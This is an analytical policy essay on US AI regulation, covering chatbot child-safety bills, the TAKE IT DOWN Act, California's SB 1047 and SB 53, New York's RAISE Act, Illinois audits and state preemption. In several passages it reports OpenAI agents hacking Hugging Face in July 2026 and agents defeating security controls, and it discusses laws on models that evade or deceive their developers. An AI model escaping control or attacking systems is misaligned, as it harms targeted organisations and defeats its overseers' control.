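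A month after the hearing, Chuck Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values and elections) and explainability, which is users' ability to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. In the speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called innovation the "north star". He argued that guardrails would support it, because public distrust could "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". Opponents of regulation usually argue that guardrails hinder innovation.

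Schumer also said companies might not add guardrails if their competitors did not have to, which is much the same reason AI lab employees later gave for wanting help to slow down. But he rejected turning back, saying, "The AI revolution is going to happen, with us or without us."

Schumer listed "being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers, but none of his four headings deals with it directly. He also planned a series of expert forums on ten topics, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios." The forums took place that autumn, and in May 2024 his bipartisan group of senators published a policy roadmap rather than a comprehensive bill.

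### What participants assumed at the Senate hearings

Montgomery's hearing was the first of six on the "Oversight of AI" that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes. The aim was to find which beliefs about AI the participants shared. Leach found three:

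- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
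- **American AI serves the nation.** Leach calls this belief AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, warned against copying China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

Someone who believes that trying to stop AI would sacrifice its benefits, fail and help a rival will see guardrails against particular harms as the natural policy.

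Leach objects that these beliefs are mostly speculation about the future, and that participants used them to excuse harm AI already does. Examples include automated scams against older people and environmental damage that falls heavily on Black communities. Participants also treated the benefits as universal without asking who would receive them. Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses describing AI as unstoppable but so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The contradiction is less serious than it looks because, as in the competition argument, American rules could stall American companies without stopping anyone else.

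The study gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme appeared, so it cannot show how dominant the three beliefs were. Its evidence that senators took these beliefs from the industry is also thin. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, but the Nvidia executive Leach quotes using it did not speak until the third.

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight purely as current members of the tech industry. It also counts Marcus and Bengio partly as industry, and both had signed the letter asking for a pause.

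### The "false choice" and the president as guardrail

In December 2026 Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat who had just co-founded a House caucus on AI safety, said that debate in Washington too often allows only two options, inaction or an outright ban on AI. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, he called this "a false choice" and asked for "smart, targeted solutions."

Whitesides is right that there are options besides inaction and a total ban, but a temporary pause is one of them. A listener who hears only of inaction, a total ban and targeted rules may forget that anyone proposed a pause, or assume that it means a ban. His description is closer to the bill by Sanders and Casar, which includes a very broad ban on superintelligence.

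In the same statement, Whitesides promised "commonsense guardrails" without naming any. Almost any politician can make that promise, and even Trump uses the word while resisting calls for AI safety rules. In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) reported that Trump's post of 14 September was the third time in three days that he had resisted such calls.

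Trump's guardrail is the president's own judgement, which fails the test set out at the start because it creates no duty that companies can know in advance or courts can enforce. It also lapses when he leaves office. Trump can therefore say he favours guardrails without agreeing to any restriction. To know what a speaker has committed to, we need to know who would have to do what, and what would happen if they did not.

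### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 deals with intimate images that people publish without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. Ted Cruz, who had warned against "European-style regulations", sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April. Thomas Massie, one of the two who voted against it, called it "a slippery slope". Trump signed it on 19 May.

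The law has two main parts:

1. **A crime.** Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the person is a child. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", which means a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Further conditions apply, such as whether the publisher meant to cause harm.
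2. **A duty to remove images.** Websites and apps that host users' content must let people report such images. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

These duties fall on people who publish images and on platforms that host them. A company that only trains an image model has no new obligation, even if the model makes forgeries easily.

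The law had advantages besides its framing. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta and Snap supported it. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, told legislators how hard it had been to get them removed. We can't tell from one law how many of its 409 votes came from its framing, its supporters or its modest requirements.

### State laws on companion chatbots

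A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. States have moved faster than Congress to regulate them, a trend that PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) attributes to a "policy vacuum" in Washington. California and New York have produced the main measures:

| Measure | Main requirements | Enforcement | Outcome |
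|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (2025) | Detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help; remind users that they are not talking to a human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025, enacted through the state budget |
| California SB 243 (2025) | A protocol for suicidal users; for known minors, break reminders and measures against sexual content | Injured people can sue | Passed 33–3 and 59–1, signed October 2025 |
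| California AB 1064 (2025) | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably cause certain harms | Attorney general and lawsuits | Passed by the legislature, vetoed October 2025 |
| New York S 9051 (2026) | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18 | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |

The last row comes from Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), whose headline calls the vote unanimous. The bill still needed the governor's approval after final passage.

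California's two bills are one of the better natural tests of framing. The sponsors of both wanted to protect children from the same products, and Governor Newsom decided on both on the same day. He signed SB 243, which mostly requires precautions, and vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might end up banning minors from using these tools altogether. Because the framing was nearly the same, the different outcomes probably reflect what each bill required. Child protection was still persuasive enough to get the stricter bill through the legislature.

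State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

### The GUARD Act and the other federal bills

Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University, reported that the bill would ban minors from using AI companions and require every chatbot to verify its users' ages. Chatbots would also have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. According to Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors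 or solicit them to harm themselves.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, sending it to the full Senate. Hawley said the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

On 29 June the House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, whose main rule for AI is that chatbots must disclose that they are not human. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) gives the vote as 267–117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. That was only 11 more votes than the bill needed.

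In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package that includes the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which now goes to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

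Senators have also introduced narrower bills. On 23 June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance describes as a federal framework for chatbot companies (*Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

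None of these federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Newsweek's article that month still listed protecting minors among the aims of pending legislation.

The chambers disagree mainly about liability, or what companies would owe to the people they harm. The Senate's KOSA includes a "duty of care" that would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The House version omits it. Cantwell and Blumenthal urged House members to reject the House package, which Cantwell called "bad legislation with a good title". Both chambers say they are protecting children, and both bills contain a section called KOSA, so neither side gains much from that framing.

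The unanimous committee votes are also weaker evidence of support than they seem, because a senator can vote for a popular bill in committee knowing that the House will probably block or weaken it. An earlier version of KOSA passed the full Senate 91–3 in 2024 but did not become law.

### Why protecting children may win votes

Maria Raine and Megan Garcia attended the Judiciary Committee's vote on the GUARD Act. Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 and Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III at 14. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, says that chatbots had encouraged both boys to harm themselves. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot Adam used, has denied responsibility for his death. More than 400 parents had written to the committee urging action. It is hard to vote against a bill in front of people who believe it would have saved their children, and supporters of a pause can't bring the victims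 of a future catastrophe to a hearing. People respond more strongly to a known person than to a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, though they disagree about how large it is.

These harms are also happening now, so lawmakers can see the kind of evidence that Johnson and others demand for a pause. For example, a senator who thinks nobody can calculate the risk of extinction can still read a court filing about one child's conversations with a chatbot.

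The bills also do not seem to slow the United States in its race with China. Banning companion chatbots for teenagers costs the companies selling them some revenue but does not delay a training run. Even proposals to override state AI laws often make an exception for laws that protect children.

But this advantage comes from what the bills require, and would remain if their sponsors never mentioned children. Some of the rules also require little that companies are not already doing. Tech Oversight notes that Character.AI, whose chatbot Setzer had used, was already limiting companion chatbots for minors before the committee voted. A bill to pause all frontier training in the name of children would be a much stronger test of whether that framing wins support.

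### Objections on speech, privacy and enforcement

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act worry that platforms will remove lawful material. A platform has 48 hours to judge a request. The FTC can act against it if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the law protects it if it removes one in good faith by mistake. The safest course is therefore to remove almost everything reported. The law gives the person who posted the material no right to contest a removal and sets no specific penalty for false reports. In his March 2025 address to Congress, Trump said he planned to use the law himself because nobody gets treated worse online. He may have been joking, but politicians could use a law meant to protect abused teenagers to suppress unflattering pictures of themselves.

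Critics of the chatbot bills object mostly to age checks. A company that must treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, and the GUARD Act would make it check every user's age. Privacy advocates have a similar objection to the KIDS Act, according to PYMNTS. They fear that adults will have to hand over more personal information. Civil liberties groups also call the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

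Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, though he accepts that Congress should examine how children use AI. Ambrose sees a "moral panic" and argues that age verification and blanket bans failed to protect children on social media. She would rather give parents better controls and target harms that researchers have documented.

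Other critics think the rules are too weak. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections, although the package's supporters say states could still go further. A reminder that a chatbot is not human may also do little for a lonely teenager who already knows that and has become attached to it anyway. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them, so they depend on the FTC to act.

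Companies can weaken a rule before it passes by helping to write it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Massie complains about this kind of capture. Public support for a cause doesn't prevent it, because a legislator can win praise for passing a child-safety law even if few voters notice which chatbots it leaves out.

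Lawmakers can't easily satisfy both the privacy critics and the enforcement critics. California's SB 243 applies its special duties only to users whom the company knows to be minors. This spares adults from proving their age, but a company can avoid those duties by not finding out how old its users are. The GUARD Act prevents this by checking everyone's age, which reduces privacy in the way its critics describe.

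### What these laws leave out

A company could obey every law and bill described here and still train a model that escapes its test environment. Many of the rules apply only when a product reaches the public or someone publishes an image. None of them would have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve a child, a companion chatbot or an intimate image.

Some of these guardrails might help a little with the larger problem. A company that has to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm needs better ways to test and control what the model does, and some of those methods may work for other dangerous behaviour. But a company could do well at training its chatbot to respond safely to distressed teenagers without making much progress on keeping a swarm of capable agents inside a test environment, which is a very different problem.

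Hawley sponsors the GUARD Act and also wants the Energy Department to test advanced models, so lawmakers can work on both problems. But a senator who votes only for the GUARD Act can truthfully tell voters that they have supported strict AI guardrails, even though the bill would not let inspectors examine training runs.

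## Transparency rules for the largest developers

Three states have passed laws regulating the companies that train frontier models, regardless of how the models are later used. California was the first. Its legislature passed two such bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Because the bills had the same author, governor and subject, comparing them is a good way to look for an effect of framing.

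### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, also summarises what the earlier one would have required of developers:

1. **Before training,** put cybersecurity safeguards in place, take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the whole system down.
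2. **Before release,** assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
3. **Afterwards,** hire an outside auditor to check compliance.

Critical harms included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the shutdown duty applied only to models under a developer's direct control. A company would not have had to disable copies that the public had downloaded.

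The attorney general could have sued if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill would also have created a state board to update the bill's scope, and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

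SB 1047 was a guardrail rather than a pause, but unlike most guardrails, it included a release ban that could have kept a finished model off the market.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 said it would slow the industry down. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill, which would have set a de facto national standard. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied that its safeguards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was, and follow it. That describes the paperwork fairly but leaves out the release ban and the penalties, which gave companies much more to worry about.

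In Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the governor agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He gave three main reasons for the veto:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
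- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He was right that these objections conflict, since addressing the first would mean writing a broader law and addressing the second a narrower one.

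### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks what they claim. Citing the example of tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, the group wanted AI companies to disclose known risks early.

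SB 53 turned part of this advice into law. A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A **large frontier developer** also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on this second group:

- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and follow it.
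- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it. Large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months.
- **Incident reports.** Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
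- **Whistleblowers.** Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines **catastrophic risk** as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.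 A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers in separate incidents would not qualify, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved a stricter version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before Wiener narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

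According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement called the law a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while the country had no comprehensive federal framework.

### What changed between the two bills

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Substance** | | |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
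| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Release allowed if the company describes its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the scope | New state board | Technology department advises the legislature |
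| **Framing** | | |
| Stated aim | Preventing catastrophic harm | Transparency about catastrophic risk |
| Origin | Wiener's own proposal | Advice from the governor's experts |
| Anthropic's description | "prescriptive technical mandates" | Practices many developers already follow |

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it ignored small developers, can't explain why he signed SB 53, because it applies to that law too. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test exempts small companies from most of the duties. Newsom's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. CalChamber and two other trade groups quoted that warning when they opposed SB 53.

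SB 53's weaker duties are a better explanation. It does not provide for stopping a release or require companies to be able to switch a model off, and its fines are trivial for companies this large. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

Industry opposition also fell. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 more guarded support. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, but none of them appears in the committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53, although several trade groups do. CalChamber and its allies thanked Wiener for his amendments while still asking for more. But companies had less reason to oppose SB 53 because it required less of them, so the drop in opposition is hard to treat as a separate cause.

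Federal inaction explains less than Newsom's signing statement suggests. Congress had not passed a general AI safety law when he vetoed the 2024 bill or when he signed the 2025 one, so its inaction alone cannot explain why he decided differently. He had already written in the veto message that a California-only approach might be justified "absent federal action by Congress". Inaction might have mattered more in 2025 if he had lost hope of federal help, since in 2024 he could still point to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

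The best argument that framing explains Newsom's signature rests on the expert report. Newsom had asked for evidence, and Wiener based the new bill on the work of Newsom's own panel. A commenter on Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, wonders whether the governor signed because he could now present the law as his own idea. That is plausible, and a panel's endorsement can make it easier for a politician to change position. But the panel also stressed independent evaluation, which Wiener had to drop. The transparency label also suits a bill only if the bill is mainly about disclosure, and the companies' lawyers would have noticed if Wiener had used it for a bill with a release ban and fines of $100 million.

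### New York's RAISE Act

New York offers a useful check because a bill's content changed there while its name and sponsors stayed the same. In 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with wording almost identical to SB 53.

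She signed the act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Her memo said that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions:

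| | Legislature's version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $5 million in computing costs for one frontier model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
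| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected from retaliation | No special protection |

Hochul asked for the rewrite, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Two of them narrowed the law. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains that a revenue test exempts many AI startups, which raise and spend billions of dollars but have little revenue, and may also exempt Chinese developers. The amended act also no longer covers models made by distillation from a frontier model.

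The legislators won some concessions in return. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Safety plans must describe in detail how a company *handles* each risk, while California's must describe how it *approaches* them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. This may be the most valuable concession, because the office could strengthen the law without new legislation.

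The original bill was framed in much the same way as the amended one, but Hochul would not accept its content. This is good evidence that the duties mattered more than the framing. It isn't conclusive, because SB 53 also let her argue that two large states should have matching rules, which Newsom could not argue in 2024.

Hochul wrote that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Gounardes called the state's law the strongest in the country, even though it had lost its audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Bores was more modest and said they had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

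### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but it did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July. Wiener considers this gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows how this could happen. It includes a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, which means a disaster on the scale described above. The remaining category, which comes closest, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

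One of Wiener's late amendments had limited some kinds of incident covered by the law to those that actually cause harm. That concession may have exempted the first major case of the kind the law was meant to reveal.

The compute threshold creates a second gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the framework and transparency reports required by SB 53 don't have to cover them. Newsom's 2024 warning about relying on size looks more justified now than it did when he signed SB 53, which relies on size too. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions.

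The public knows little about how well companies have complied. The first annual reports from the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general are due on the same date and will give anonymised totals of incidents and whistleblower complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations.

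California has at least investigated the July attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also alleges that the company stonewalled state investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

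SB 53, California's transparency law, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but states could sue companies for misleading the public long before the law existed. The lawsuit is therefore better evidence that California is willing to act than that SB 53 works.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Defenders of these laws say that legislators need information before they can write good rules. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and twelve colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose what they know lets lawmakers act now and learn what to do next. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last, and lists better incident reporting and a response to recursive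 self-improvement among the remaining work. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, is one of the writers, so the report partly assesses its own writers' advice.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that it and many rivals already published safety policies, but that competition could tempt them to cut back as models grew more powerful. Requiring everyone to keep publishing reduces that temptation. The law also makes these voluntary commitments binding, because a large developer can now be fined for ignoring its own framework.

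A weakness of SB 53 is that developers write their own frameworks. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and SB 53 gives officials no power to reject a framework they think is inadequate.

The law may even reward companies for promising less. Suppose one developer commits to ten specific tests before each release and another says only that it will test as appropriate. If both run eight tests, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. Public pressure and New York's requirement for detail both push companies to be specific, but their lawyers will usually prefer vaguer wording.

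The fines are too small to affect companies' decisions much. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Bad publicity could cost a company far more, but only if people find out about the violation. Moses argues that developers' own risk reports have consistently understated threats and omitted important incidents, and wants outside evaluators to have more access.

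So far the evidence on Ziosi's central claim is mixed. Policymakers learned a great deal from the July attack, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. A broader definition of an incident would fix that, though it would not give the state any say over what a company does after making its disclosures.

### Stricter rules in 2026

Illinois addressed part of this problem with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such mandate in the country, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Both chambers had passed the bill by late June, so the July attack can't have influenced the votes.

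Wiener had dropped audits to satisfy opponents, and Hochul had struck them out, but Illinois legislators passed them almost unanimously. This suggests that audits could win support, at least once two other states had made the rest of the law normal. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, so a company could pass an audit by following a bad plan. The framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which gives companies time to prepare.

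Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Developers are unlikely to build separate models for the rest of the country, so the three laws work much like a national standard unless Congress overrides them.

California took up auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Moses notes that neither bill requires a developer to undergo an audit.

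Newsom then went much further on 18 September, when he told state agencies to study onsite auditors, a wider definition of reportable incidents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders continually checking that it works. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) observed that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), call for state-written safety standards and mandatory independent testing both during training and after release. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

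These proposals are tougher than SB 1047 in at least two ways. Under that bill, the developer would have kept control of the off switch, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order. The bill also put no limit on how fast AI could improve itself, and such a limit could amount to a slowdown.

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives his reasons for changing his mind. It cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, and calls from industry leaders for a slower pace and stricter rules. These events and the industry's warnings had made it easier to support powers he had rejected two years earlier. A gentler framing cannot explain the change, since a kill switch sounds more alarming than anything in SB 53.

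Recommending them also carried little political risk for Newsom, because he leaves office in January and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto the bills. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would not apply until 2028 unless two thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

Even then, it might not satisfy people who want a pause. The commenter who wondered about Newsom's motives expects safety requirements to be "more like a speedbump than a real delay" and would rather the state slow down training itself.

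## The dispute over whether states may regulate AI

Congress could override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, often using the same argument about China that they use against a pause. No such bill has yet passed both chambers.

A federal law can set a **floor**, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a **ceiling**, which they may not exceed. The moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their rules but created no federal rules to replace them, which is unusual, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025).

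### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium mainly object to a patchwork of state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's AI task force, told a committee in May 2025 that companies would struggle with 50 different sets of rules. His colleague Laurel Lee added that large companies might manage but small ones could not. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee and introduced the moratorium, wanted to "win the battle against China" and said that regulating like Europe or California would make the United States uncompetitive, according to Independent Women (2025), a conservative group.

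The same group counted about 1,000 AI bills introduced in just over four months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so this number exaggerates the burden. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which is sympathetic to the moratorium, reported nearly 100 state AI laws.

The cost of a patchwork of state laws also depends on how the laws differ. A company can meet both New York's and California's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting New York's, which is shorter, so the second law adds some paperwork but does not double the work. If one state required what another prohibited, the company would need two versions of its product, which could be very expensive.

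The frontier laws are mostly compatible with one another and exempt small companies from most of their requirements, so Lee's argument applies better to laws about how businesses use AI, which can affect firms of any size.

### The case for letting states act

Opponents of the moratorium complained most often that Congress had no rules of its own to offer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum". Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, said Congress was quite capable of "failing to act while also banning states from acting" (Fortune, 2025). Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, likewise complained that Congress wanted to "tie our hands" instead of offering solutions (The Financial Express).

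Some critics also argued that a moratorium would violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Obernolte pointed to Congress's power over interstate commerce. His argument is strong for software that companies sell nationwide, but that does not make it wise to override a state's rules about its own elections. Half the states already had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns.

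Some Democrats on the committee also thought state experiments could help Congress write better federal rules.

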